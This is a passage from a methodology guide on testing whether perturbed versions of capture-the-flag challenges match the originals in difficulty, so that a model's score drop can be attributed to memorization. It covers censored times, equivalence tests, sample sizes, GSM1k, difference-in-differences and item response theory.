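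Handwritten records are less reliable. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (2017), students attacked programs and wrote down when they started and finished each task. They were asked to leave out time spent on setup and on questions to the assistants, so the recorded times were partly estimates. The experiment supplied a tested project file so that nobody lost time getting the program to compile, a common source of delay.

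The evaluator should log computation time separately from the time people spend working. Suppose people work for 30 minutes on each version, but the final key search takes 2 minutes on the original and 20 on the perturbed version. The total rises from 32 to 50 minutes, although the thinking is no harder. The longer search would still matter for a model with a one-hour session, so the evaluator should keep both times and compare searches on the same hardware.

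Payment should also be the same for both versions. Lyptus offered up to $100 an hour. An hourly rate pays people for their time, and a small bonus for each flag gives them a reason to keep trying. A larger bonus for being first would encourage racing, which makes competition times so different from ordinary working times.

### Attempts that run out of time

Some people will not finish. If the limit is two hours, the evaluator knows only that an unsuccessful participant would have needed more than two hours, if that person could have solved the challenge at all. Statisticians call this a censored time. Leaving out such attempts can reverse the result, as in this invented example with nine people per version:

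| | Original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Solve times in minutes | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 25, 45, 55, 65, 85 |
| Unsolved after 120 minutes | 2 | 4 |
| Mean time of those who solved it | 61 | 55 |
| Median time of all nine | 70 | 85 |

Averaging only the successful attempts makes the perturbed version look easier, because it leaves out the slowest people. Counting each failure as 120 minutes would help, but it would still understate how long those people needed. We can find the median without guessing their times as long as more than half the group finishes. Here the median is the fifth-fastest of nine times, and both groups had at least five solvers.

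The same caution applies to RAND's figures on speed. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI access were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with access were 1.4 times as fast as those without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even if they had been, the comparisons would have included only people who finished, and AI access may have changed who finished.

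When participants stop at different times, the evaluator can use a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of people who would still be working after any given time t:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every solve time up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of people still working just before a solve, and dᵢ is the number who solve the challenge at that moment. Suppose nine people start and one finishes after 30 minutes. The share still working is 8/9, or 89%. Someone leaves at 45 minutes because of a fire alarm, so seven remain. When one of them finishes at 50 minutes, the estimate becomes 8/9 × 6/7, or 76%. The person who left is included in nᵢ only for solves before 45 minutes.

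This works only if leaving is unrelated to the person's progress. People who give up because they are stuck would probably have been slower than those who continue, so a perturbed version that frustrates more people would lose more of its slowest solvers. It is better to ask everyone to continue until the time limit, and to count anyone who refuses as not having solved the challenge by then.

The time limit has to be the same for both versions and fixed in advance, since the difference in how many people solve each version can depend on it. In the example with nine people per version, 4 people had solved the original and 3 had solved the perturbed version after one hour, and after two hours the counts were 7 and 5. A small trial with people who won't take part in the main study can show whether the limit is long enough.

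If the challenges are too hard for the participants, as RAND's were, almost nobody will solve either version, and the solve rates will be nearly equal however much difficulty the perturbation has added. The evaluator could record intermediate steps, such as when each person first triggers the flaw, to see whether one version slows people down before they reach the solution. It is better to take these from the activity logs than to ask questions along the way, because a question can give a hint. One of Cybench's guiding questions, for example, is which file contains the account credentials, which tells a solver what to look for.

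Recruiting stronger people is the other solution, but it gets expensive. If 20 experts attempt each version of one challenge for eight hours at $100 an hour, testing both versions costs $32,000. For long challenges, most evaluators will have to settle for timing fewer people and rely more on the other checks.

### Separating renaming from restructuring

Perturbations often change several things at once, and timing people on the finished version measures only the combined effect. Experiments on obfuscated code offer a way to separate the effects. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) tests people on code altered to different degrees. The first level replaces the original names with incoherent ones. A variant uses misleading names instead, so the function `fibfib` becomes `smoothArea` and its input `n` becomes `_lastNSecs`. Control-flow flattening cuts the code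 into blocks and adds a dispatcher that decides which block runs next, which makes the original order hard to follow. The highest level combines renaming and flattening.

An evaluator could borrow this design by adding a third version that changes only the names. With three challenges and three groups, each person can still see just one version of each challenge, and every group gets one original, one renamed version and one full perturbation. Suppose the median times, after adjusting for skill, are 40 minutes for the original, 50 with new names and 80 with new names and restructured code. Renaming added 25% to the original time, and restructuring added 60% to the renamed version's time. The evaluator might then keep the new names and look for a change to the code that adds less time.

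Time alone may miss the effect of misleading names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which compares people and models on these kinds of obfuscation, warns that such names can lead to highly confident misinterpretations. In a CTF challenge, a solver might quickly submit a wrong flag, or spend an hour on an attack that a function's name suggested. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* tested the correctness of an attack separately from the time it took. For a perturbed challenge, the log should include wrong submissions and abandoned approaches as well as the final time, so that the evaluator can tell whether the new version takes more work or is just misleading.

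## Deciding whether the measured difficulty is close enough

In the four-challenge example above, people took about 19% longer on the perturbed versions. The evaluator has to decide whether 19% is small enough to ignore, and whether the true figure could be much larger. Drug researchers have a standard method for such decisions that also works for solve times. They use it to show that a generic drug delivers about as much of its active ingredient as the original.

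### Why a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence

Finding no statistically significant difference between two versions doesn't show that they are equally hard. Small and noisy studies rarely find significant differences of any size, so if a nonsignificant result counts as a match, a poor study is more likely to find one than a good study.

Suppose eight matched pairs of people attempt one challenge, with one person from each pair on each version. The perturbed version takes 30% longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% less time to 115% more, assuming the spread used for the sample sizes below. The difference isn't significant because the interval includes zero difference, but the perturbed version might still take twice as long. Even a measured increase of 60% wouldn't have been significant in this study.

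The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model (a copy made smaller to save memory) performs as well as its original. In all 16 cases, the researchers had not stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

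Drug researchers once tried to solve the problem by also requiring that a study's statistical power, its estimated chance of detecting a difference as large as the acceptable limit, be at least 80%. Schuirmann's *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) showed that this rule can penalize precise studies. In one example, the limit is 20 units and the measured difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the drugs count as equivalent under the rule. With a standard error of 2, they don't, because the difference is statistically significant, even though the second study gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

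### The two one-sided tests

Schuirmann recommended a procedure called two one-sided tests, or TOST. It starts by assuming that the versions differ by at least the equivalence margin, and concludes that they are equivalent only if the data contradict this. If θ is the true difference and δ is the margin, the two hypotheses are:

not equivalent: θ ≤ −δ or θ ≥ δ

equivalent: −δ < θ < δ

The evaluator calculates two statistics from the measured difference d and its standard error SE:

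t₁ = (d + δ) / SE

t₂ = (δ − d) / SE

A large t₁ is evidence against the perturbed version being too much easier than the original, and a large t₂ is evidence against it being too much harder. To conclude equivalence at the 5% level, both must reach t₀.₉₅, the value that a t-distribution exceeds 5% of the time. This value is about 1.80 for 12 pairs and approaches 1.645 in large studies.

A simpler way to apply the same rule is to calculate the 90% confidence interval, d ± t₀.₉₅ × SE, and check whether all of it lies between −δ and δ. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that the interval and the tests always give the same decision. A 90% interval, rather than a 95% one, is enough to keep the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to at most 5%, because it leaves 5% on each side and the true difference can be beyond only one limit at a time.

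In Schuirmann's example, the 90% interval is −0.9 to 20.9 with the larger standard error and 6.4 to 13.6 with the smaller one. Only the more precise study now shows equivalence, as it should. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) specifies a 95% interval, which halves the permitted error rate to 2.5%.

Testing a study's results for both difference and equivalence gives four possible outcomes. The next table shows invented results for the ratio of perturbed to original solve time, with an equivalence margin of 0.80 to 1.25.

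| Measured ratio | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 0.90 to 1.17 | 0.88 to 1.20 | Equivalent, with no significant difference |
| 1.12 | 1.03 to 1.22 | 1.02 to 1.24 | Equivalent, although there is a small real difference |
| 1.40 | 1.15 to 1.71 | 1.11 to 1.77 | Different, and not shown to be equivalent |
| 1.10 | 0.79 to 1.53 | 0.74 to 1.63 | Undecided |

The last study measured a smaller difference than the second, but its estimate is too imprecise to support any conclusion. The evaluator needs more data before accepting or rejecting the version it tested.

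### Applying the tests to solve times

Solve times suit ratios better than differences in minutes, because ten extra minutes matter a great deal on a 15-minute challenge and hardly at all on a five-hour one. For each pair, the evaluator calculates

dᵢ = ln(perturbed time / original time)

and then finds the mean and standard deviation of these values. On this scale, a doubling (+0.69) and a halving (−0.69) are equally far from zero. A margin of 25% becomes ln 1.25, or 0.223, and the permitted ratios run from 1/1.25 = 0.80 to 1.25. The FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends the same limits for most generic drugs, also with a 90% interval on a log scale. That is a convention about drug levels in the blood, so an evaluator who uses it for hacking challenges still has to justify it.

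A pair can be two people of similar skill who attempt different versions of one challenge, in which case the result applies to that challenge. A pair can also be the two versions of one challenge, compared by the average log time of several people on each version. The result then applies to the average of a set of challenges. An evaluator with 20 pairs of people on each of four challenges shouldn't treat them as 80 independent pairs, because all 20 pairs on a challenge share the perturbation's effect on that challenge.

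In the four-challenge example, the ratios after adjusting for skill were 1.20, 1.20, 1.10 and 1.25. Their logs have a mean of 0.171 and a standard deviation of 0.054, so the standard error is 0.054/√4 = 0.027. With four pairs, t₀.₉₅ is 2.35, and the 90% interval runs from 0.107 to 0.234, or from 1.11 to 1.26 as ratios. The perturbed versions narrowly fail a margin of 1.25 but would meet a margin of 1.5. Ratios from real challenges would rarely agree this closely, so four of them would usually give a far wider interval.

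### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on the size of the memorization effect the evaluator hopes to find. If a difficulty shift within the margin could produce the whole effect, meeting the margin does little to rule out difficulty as the cause.

The European Medicines Agency describes a similar calculation for trials that compare a new drug with an established one. If earlier trials show that the established drug beats a placebo by at least 10 units, a margin of 4 allows the new drug to be at most 4 units worse, so it still beats the placebo by at least 6. An evaluator looking for a memorization effect of 10 percentage points could likewise allow a difficulty shift of 4 points. If the model's score then fell by 10 points, the permitted shift would explain at most 4, leaving at least 6 for memorization, surface sensitivity and chance.

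This margin is in points of solve rate, so the evaluator has to convert it into solve time. One way is to assume that log solve times follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the perturbation multiplies everyone's time by the same factor r. If the original's solve rate within the time limit is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the perturbed version's is

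Φ(z − ln r / σ)

The times on *CorpoFeed* in the previous section imply a σ of about 0.83, which gives these losses:

| Perturbed time ÷ original time | Loss if 50% solve the original | Loss if 80% solve the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 1.25 | 11 points | 8 points |
| 1.5 | 19 points | 16 points |
| 2 | 30 points | 30 points |

By this estimate, a 25% margin is too wide to detect a 10-point memorization effect but could be reasonable for a 30-point one. The figures apply to people working under a fixed time limit, not to models.

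Lakens and the European Medicines Agency disagree about what to do when the right margin would require an impossibly large study. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. The agency rejects setting an arbitrary margin just because a study can achieve it, and would rather have researchers acknowledge that they can't show equivalence. The agency's position fits this use better because the memorization effect provides a basis for the margin. An evaluator whose study is only large enough to support a margin of 2 should say so and look only for very large effects.

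The evaluator also has to fix the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it is easy to choose one just wide enough to contain the interval. Reporting the narrowest margin that the data would have met is still useful, as long as nobody presents it as a passed test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds. The four-challenge example rules out an average slowdown of more than 26%, whatever margin the evaluator chose.

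### How many pairs the test needs

If the true difference is zero, the number of pairs needed is approximately

n = ((z₀.₉₅ + z₁₋β/₂) × s / δ)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the log differences, and β is the accepted chance of failing to show equivalence when the versions are equally hard. For 80% power, β is 0.2 and the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. With an s of 0.6:

| Margin | δ | Pairs needed |
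|---|---|---|
| 25% (0.80 to 1.25) | 0.223 | 62 |
| Factor of 1.5 (0.67 to 1.5) | 0.405 | 19 |
| Factor of 2 (0.5 to 2) | 0.693 | 7 |

If each pair is two matched people, 62 pairs means 124 participants for a single challenge. The smallest figure, seven pairs, is too low because the formula uses the normal distribution instead of the t-distribution. Seven pairs give only about 70% power, and about eight are needed to reach 80%. The FDA requires at least 12 people with usable data, even when a calculation gives fewer.

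The formula divides β by two because the test can fail at either limit. Singh uses the full β, which would reduce the sample for the 25% margin from 62 pairs to 45, but the real power would then be about 60%. Singh's published sample sizes are too small for the same reason. For example, Singh gives 2,730 test questions for one comparison of two compressed models with a margin of 2 points, but the formula above gives about 3,800.

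An s of 0.6 also requires good matching. If solve times vary as much as they did on *CorpoFeed*, the log difference between two randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of almost 1.2. That doubles s and quadruples the required sample, to about 250, 75 and 26 pairs. Averaging the times of ten unmatched people on each version reduces the standard deviation for one challenge to about 0.38, and 25 challenges would then be enough for a 25% margin if the perturbation affected them all equally.

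If the perturbed version truly takes 10% longer, the number of matched pairs needed rises from 62 to 137, because only the gap between 10% and 25% is left for error. A perturbation probably has some effect on difficulty, so planning for a small shift is safer than planning for none. The 4-point margin from the earlier example corresponds to a slowdown of about 9% when half the solvers succeed, and would require more than 400 pairs even if the true difference were zero.

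### GSM1k, a precedent from mathematics

Zhang, Da and colleagues faced the same question in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wanted to know whether models had memorized GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, so they commissioned a new set, GSM1k, that no model could have seen. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. To attribute the drop to memorization, the researchers had to show that GSM1k wasn't harder than GSM8k.

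The researchers first matched the new problems to GSM8k by number of steps. They estimated the steps in each GSM8k problem with a program that counted the calculations marked in its solution. Writers then received three examples with a given number of steps and wrote new problems with the same number. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. This check and a quality audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers, which can make problems harder for models, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to bring the distribution of answers closer to GSM8k's. They acknowledge that the step counts are rough and don't necessarily reflect difficulty.

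The next check was an odd-one-out test. Nineteen people who hadn't written any of the problems saw sets of five, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for spotting the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If the attempts were independent, the 90% interval is about 19.9% to 23.8%, so people could hardly tell the problems apart. This is good evidence that the styles are similar but weak evidence that the difficulty is equal, because problems that look alike can differ in difficulty, as RSA challenges with exponents of 3 and 65,537 can.

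The most direct evidence came from a timed test in which fourteen people solved as many GSM8k problems as they could in 15 minutes, with a reward based on the number solved. The researchers repeated the test with GSM1k. The average number solved was 4.07 for GSM8k (standard deviation 0.93) and 4.36 for GSM1k (standard deviation 1.11). Zhang, Da and colleagues concluded that GSM1k was comparable in difficulty and perhaps slightly easier. They also compared scores from two older models, which the next section discusses.

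They didn't report an equivalence test, but we can calculate one from these figures if we treat the results as two independent groups of 14:

difference = 4.36 − 4.07 = 0.29 problems

SE = √((0.93² + 1.11²) / 14) = 0.387

90% interval = 0.29 ± 1.706 × 0.387 = −0.37 to +0.95 problems

Relative to the 4.07 old problems people solved, that range is −9% to +23%. With a margin of ±10%, GSM1k would have passed the test against being too hard, because the data rule out that people solve over 10% fewer of the new problems. It would have failed the test against being too easy, because the data don't rule out that they solve over 10% more.

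The first result matters more for a model whose accuracy fell, and it makes extra difficulty an unlikely explanation. It doesn't completely rule out that explanation, because the number of problems people solve in 15 minutes isn't the same measure as a model's accuracy without that time limit. The second result matters for models whose accuracy didn't fall, which included most of the leading ones, because easier new problems could have hidden some memorization. Some models, especially in the Claude family, did better on GSM1k, which fits the idea that it is slightly easier.

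The benchmark *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) generated eight kinds of logic puzzle in English and Korean with the same settings, and set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points in advance. For 12 models, the English score minus the Korean score ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test. The study tested only models, so it can't separate puzzle difficulty from the models' command of each language.

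### Equivalence on average and in each pair

These two studies compared average results over a whole set. A set can pass that test even if many of its pairs are badly mismatched, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

A model's score can change even when the average difficulty does not. If two challenges each take a person 40 minutes, and the perturbation doubles one to 80 minutes and halves the other to 20, the geometric mean of the two ratios is √(2 × 0.5) = 1. A model that can solve only challenges that take people less than an hour would solve both originals but just one perturbed version. Its score would fall from 100% to 50% even if it had memorized nothing. If the originals took 80 minutes and the perturbed versions 160 and 40, the same model's score would rise from 0% to 50%.

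Singh found a lot of this cancellation in language models. Two compressed copies of one model answered the same 1,000 GSM8K problems and scored within 0.58 points of each other. Yet 9.12% of the problems were solved only by the first copy, and 8.54% only by the second. In public records of other comparisons, 145 showed equal scores, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

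*NOLLI* may contain a milder case. The model that Choi and colleagues used to set the difficulty levels averaged 52.4% on the English puzzles and 52.5% on the Korean ones. But it scored 42% in Korean and at most 35% in English on the hardest level of one number-guessing game. With 100 puzzles in each language, a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance, but we can't tell from the nearly equal averages whether it was.

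Drug research makes a related distinction between average equivalence, which compares two means, and individual equivalence, which concerns whether two treatments are interchangeable. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* covers individual equivalence. The kind an evaluator needs depends on the claim. To say that a model memorized *Dynastic* in particular, the evaluator has to show that the two versions of *Dynastic* are equally hard. For a claim about a model's score over 40 challenges, the evaluator needs to show equivalence on average and have some assurance that the individual shifts are small.

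Showing equivalence separately for each of 40 challenges with a 25% margin would take 62 matched pairs per challenge, or 4,960 timed attempts in total. A factor-of-two margin would take only eight pairs per challenge, or 640 attempts in total, but a doubled solve time would be enough to invalidate many comparisons.

A less demanding option is to estimate how much the true shifts vary between challenges. Suppose the measured log ratios for a set of challenges have a standard deviation of 0.45, and differences between people would alone produce a standard deviation of 0.38, as with ten people per version. Variances add, so the true shifts have a standard deviation of about √(0.45² − 0.38²) = 0.24. If they follow a normal distribution around zero, about 95% of the true ratios lie between 0.62 and 1.6. The set could therefore be equivalent on average even though several of its challenges became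 50% slower or faster. The evaluator can then revise the most extreme pairs and time the new versions with new people.

### Attempts without a solve time

People who don't finish have no solve time, so the evaluator can't calculate a log ratio for them. Recording the time limit as their solve time makes the versions look more alike than they are. Suppose three matched people need 60, 100 and 160 minutes for the original, and their partners need 50% longer for the perturbed version, or 90, 150 and 240 minutes. With a limit of 120 minutes, the recorded times are 60, 100 and 120 for the original and 90, 120 and 120 for the perturbed version. The average ratio drops from 1.50 to 1.22, which is inside a 25% margin.

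The European Medicines Agency warns that a flaw that makes two treatments look alike can produce a false finding of equivalence in an equivalence test, whereas in a test for a difference it usually hides a real effect. The agency regards a third group on a placebo as a direct check that a trial can detect differences. An evaluator could similarly add a third, deliberately harder version of the challenge and distrust the study if it fails to detect the difference in difficulty.

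If only a few people run out of time, the evaluator can compare the median times from Kaplan–Meier curves. The 90% interval for their ratio can come from bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the participants. If many people run out of time, it is better to compare the shares who solved each version within the limit. The same two tests apply, with this 90% interval for the difference between solve rates p₁ and p₂:

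(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If 42 of 60 people solve the original (70%) and 39 of another 60 solve the perturbed version (65%), the difference is 5 points, with an interval from −9 to +19. Because the interval extends beyond 10 points, the result doesn't meet a 10-point margin. If the true solve rate is 70% for both versions, an 80% chance of meeting that margin would require about 360 people per version. The sample has to be this large because, in a solve rate, someone who finishes in ten minutes counts the same as someone who barely makes the limit.

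*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* tests the ratio of two rates instead, with limits of 0.80 and 1.25. Those limits can be too wide for solve rates. If 90% solve the original, a ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a perturbed rate of 72%, a loss of 18 points. A margin in points is also easier to compare with the memorization effect.

### Testing many pairs at once

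An evaluator who tests 40 pairs separately and keeps those that pass will probably keep some bad ones. If every pair were exactly at the margin, each would have a 5% chance of passing. Two would pass on average, and the chance of at least one false pass would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

Whether this needs a correction depends on how the evaluator uses the results. The FDA makes the same distinction for studies of several new versions of a drug. If all of them have to pass, no correction is necessary, because one bad version fails the whole set. If only one has to pass, a correction may be needed. Keeping the pairs that pass and dropping the rest is closer to the second case.

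Choi and colleagues used Holm's correction. The p-value for each equivalence test is the larger of the p-values from its two one-sided tests. The evaluator sorts these from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For four pairs with p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.060, the first limit is 0.0125 and the second is 0.0167. Only the first pair passes, because 0.020 is above the second limit. Without the correction, the first three pairs would have passed.

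With 40 pairs of challenges, the first limit is 0.00125. A challenge needs about 134 matched pairs of people to have an 80% chance of meeting that limit with a 25% margin, compared with 62 without a correction. Requiring all 40 pairs of challenges to pass avoids the correction but is even less practical. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, the chance that 40 truly equivalent pairs all pass is 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500.

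Most evaluators will therefore do better to use equivalence on average as the main test and the results for individual pairs to find versions that need revision. They should decide which pairs to revise or drop before running the model under test. Otherwise they could remove pairs that don't fit the result they expect.

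## Using AI models to check difficulty

Showing that 40 pairs of challenges are equally hard for people can take hundreds or thousands of timed attempts. AI models can make that many attempts far more cheaply. Their results reflect surface sensitivity as well as the difficulty shift, and the evaluator has to subtract both from the observed fall.

The hard part is finding results that memory of the originals hasn't affected. Evaluators have three ways to look for them.

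| Check | What the evaluator compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | Both versions, attempted by models trained before the original's publication | These models haven't seen the original, and the perturbation affects them about as much as the tested model |
| Post-cutoff challenges | The tested model's fall on public challenges and its fall on newer ones changed in the same way | The model hasn't seen the newer challenges, and the change costs about as much on both sets |
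| Item response model | Difficulty estimates for both versions, calculated from many models' results | One ability score per model predicts its results on both versions, and the models haven't memorized the originals |

### Models older than the challenge

*Dynastic* came out in early 2024. If a model whose training data ends in 2023 solves it more often than the version that shifts by 3i + 5, memory of *Dynastic* can't be the reason.

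Old models are often too weak for this check, because a model that fails the original can't do worse on the perturbed version. In the GSM1k study, two of them scored about the same on the old and new problems, but they solved so few of either that a difference would hardly have shown. CTF challenges pose the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench, and the average scores, with partial credit for subtasks, ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 out of 1.

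Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to compare models from before and after each benchmark's release. Among 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a reference. A larger set of 69 models included a few older ones, but they were so much weaker than the rest that two ways of averaging the same results gave effects in opposite directions. The estimate became stable only for a benchmark released near the middle of the range of the models' training dates, where older and newer models overlapped in ability. An evaluator should therefore choose reference models only slightly older than the challenge.

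The training date needs some margin, though. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on coding problems published before and after their training data ended, and suggests that GPT-3.5 may have seen some of the later problems, perhaps during fine-tuning. Older models can also fail on different tasks than the tested model does. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

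The best reference is a clean copy of the tested model, though few evaluators can get one for a commercial model. Xiao and Cheng had clean copies of Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, paraphrasing lowered the scores of both the clean and the contaminated models by about 21 points. Without a reference, Xiao and Cheng would have mistaken that drop for memorization. Across four benchmarks, subtracting the clean models' drop left an average drop of 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 points for models trained only on legitimate training data.

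As a compromise, Dekoninck and colleagues build their conversion curve from reference models that may be contaminated. They test each one against the others and can remove any that look suspicious. Any contaminated model that remains makes the test less likely to flag a model, because its inflated score raises the score expected of a clean one.

### The same perturbation on newer challenges

The post-cutoff check keeps the tested model and changes the challenges. The evaluator applies the same kind of perturbation to challenges published after the model's training data ends. In the earlier example, the model fell from 80% to 60% on 40 public challenges. Suppose it also attempts 50 post-cutoff challenges:

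| | Original | Perturbed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public challenges | 32 solved (80%) | 24 solved (60%) | 20 points |
| 50 post-cutoff challenges | 25 solved (50%) | 19 solved (38%) | 12 points |

The model can't have memorized the newer challenges, so its 12-point drop on them comes from the change in difficulty, the model's sensitivity to surface changes, and chance. If the perturbation lowers the score by as much on the public challenges, memorization and chance account for the remaining 20 − 12 = 8 points of the drop there.

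Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to measure what language models retain from their training text. They compared how much a model's predictions improved on text it had just trained on and on text it never saw. Their estimate depends on two assumptions, which carry over to CTF challenges:

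- **Parallel trends.** Without memorization, the perturbation would have lowered the model's score equally on both sets.
- **No anticipation.** In the study by Lesci and colleagues, this means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Here, it means that memory of the original doesn't help on the perturbed version.

The model under test should take this check itself, because models differ in how they respond to perturbations. *VAR-MATH* (2025) changed the numbers in problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, scores fell by amounts ranging from 4.6% for SRPO-Qwen-32B to 21.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. If an evaluator had used one of these models as the reference for the other, the subtraction would have been badly wrong.

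Editing both sets by the same amount doesn't guarantee parallel trends. *VeRA* (2026), which also generated variants of AIME problems, made edits of similar size to the 2024 and 2025 problems, but scores fell twice as much on the 2024 problems. Models may have memorized more of the older problems, or the edits may have made those problems harder, and we can't determine which from the size of the edits.

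### Points or log-odds

Subtracting percentage points assumes that a perturbation lowers a model's solve rate by the same number of points whether the rate starts at 80% or 50%. That can't hold near the ends of the scale. If a model solved 90% of the perturbed public challenges, adding back 12 points would predict that it solves 102% of the originals without memorization.

Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a solve rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. In the example:

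public: ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.80/0.20) = 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98

post-cutoff: ln(0.38/0.62) − ln(0.50/0.50) = −0.49 − 0 = −0.49

Half of the fall therefore remains after the subtraction, compared with 40% when measured in percentage points. To convert the result back to a solve rate, we add the loss of 0.49 to the log-odds of the 60% solve rate on the perturbed public challenges. This gives log-odds of 0.90, so without memorization the model would have solved about 71% of the originals. It solved 80%, so the estimated memorization effect is 9 points instead of 8. For a model that solves 90% of the perturbed challenges, the same calculation predicts that it could solve 94% of the originals.

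The two scales rest on different assumptions, and the data in the table can't show which is right. If parallel trends hold for an outcome, they generally won't hold for its logarithm (*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, 2022). The choice of scale stops mattering only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes (*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, 2020). A practical remedy is to choose post-cutoff challenges whose perturbed versions the model solves about as often as the perturbed public ones. If both rates were 60%, an equal loss in points would also be an equal loss in log-odds. Matching on the original versions would work less well because memorization may have raised the model's score on the public ones.

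### How uncertain the 8 points are

If we treat the four results as independent samples, the standard error of the 20-point fall is 10.0 points and that of the 12-point fall is 9.9. The standard error of the difference is

√(10.0² + 9.9²) = 14 points

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −20 to +36 points. In log-odds, the difference is 0.49, with an interval from −0.79 to 1.77. Both intervals are compatible with no memorization and with a great deal of it.

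Comparing the two versions of each challenge gives a narrower interval, because a challenge usually has the same result on both. Suppose the perturbation turned ten solves into failures and two failures into solves on the public challenges, and eight solves into failures and two failures into solves on the post-cutoff challenges. The standard error would drop to 10 points, and the interval would narrow to −12 to +28 points. If results changed at these rates, the evaluator would need about 550 challenges in each set for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect. With the existing 40 public and 50 post-cutoff challenges, the effect would have to be about 28 points for the same chance of detection.

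Running a model several times on each version reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it can't replace a larger set of challenges. When calculating an interval by resampling, the evaluator should keep all the runs on both versions of a challenge together.

### When the subtraction fails

The perturbation may affect the two sets differently. Suppose most of the public challenges come with readable source code, while most of the newer ones are compiled programs without function names. Renaming every function would remove clues only from the challenges with source code. Performance would then fall on the public set but almost not at all on the newer one, and the evaluator would mistake the effect of the lost clues for memorization. The two sets should therefore have a similar mix of categories, code lengths and file types.

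Newer challenges may also differ because organizers design them with AI in mind. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) advises organizers to create interactive challenges that people can solve but that are hard for agents to operate. If the tested model already fails most of these, a perturbation can't lower its score much, and the evaluator will again subtract too little.

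The opposite error occurs if the model has seen some of the supposedly new challenges, for instance because an organizer reused an old one. Part of the 12-point fall would then be due to memorization, and subtracting the fall would hide memorization on the public set. Memorization can also be hidden if it also helps the model solve the perturbed versions. Xiao and Cheng's method missed models trained on the paraphrased questions, for which the corrected effect was −9.1 points.

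An older model can help test the parallel-trends assumption. If its training data ends before either set came out, it can't have memorized either one, so its performance should fall by about the same amount on both. A clear difference would mean that the perturbation adds more difficulty to one set than to the other, at least for that model.

### Estimating difficulty from many models

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to language models that answered the same questions in different languages. For model m and version v of a challenge, the formula is

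P(m solves v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵥ))

where θₘ is the model's ability and bᵥ is the version's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves that version half the time.

The log-odds of success are simply θₘ − bᵥ. When the same model attempts both versions, its ability cancels out, and the difference between its log-odds is the difference between the two difficulties. The loss of 0.49 on the post-cutoff challenges therefore corresponds to a rise of 0.49 in b. By this formula, the same rise costs different models different numbers of points:

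| Solve rate on the original | Solve rate on the perturbed version | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| 20% | 13% | 7 points |
| 5% | 3% | 2 points |

To estimate the shift in difficulty, the evaluator enters the original and the perturbed version as separate items and gives each model a single ability for both. If the software fits the versions separately, it should set the average ability to zero in both fits, because setting the average difficulty to zero would erase the shift.

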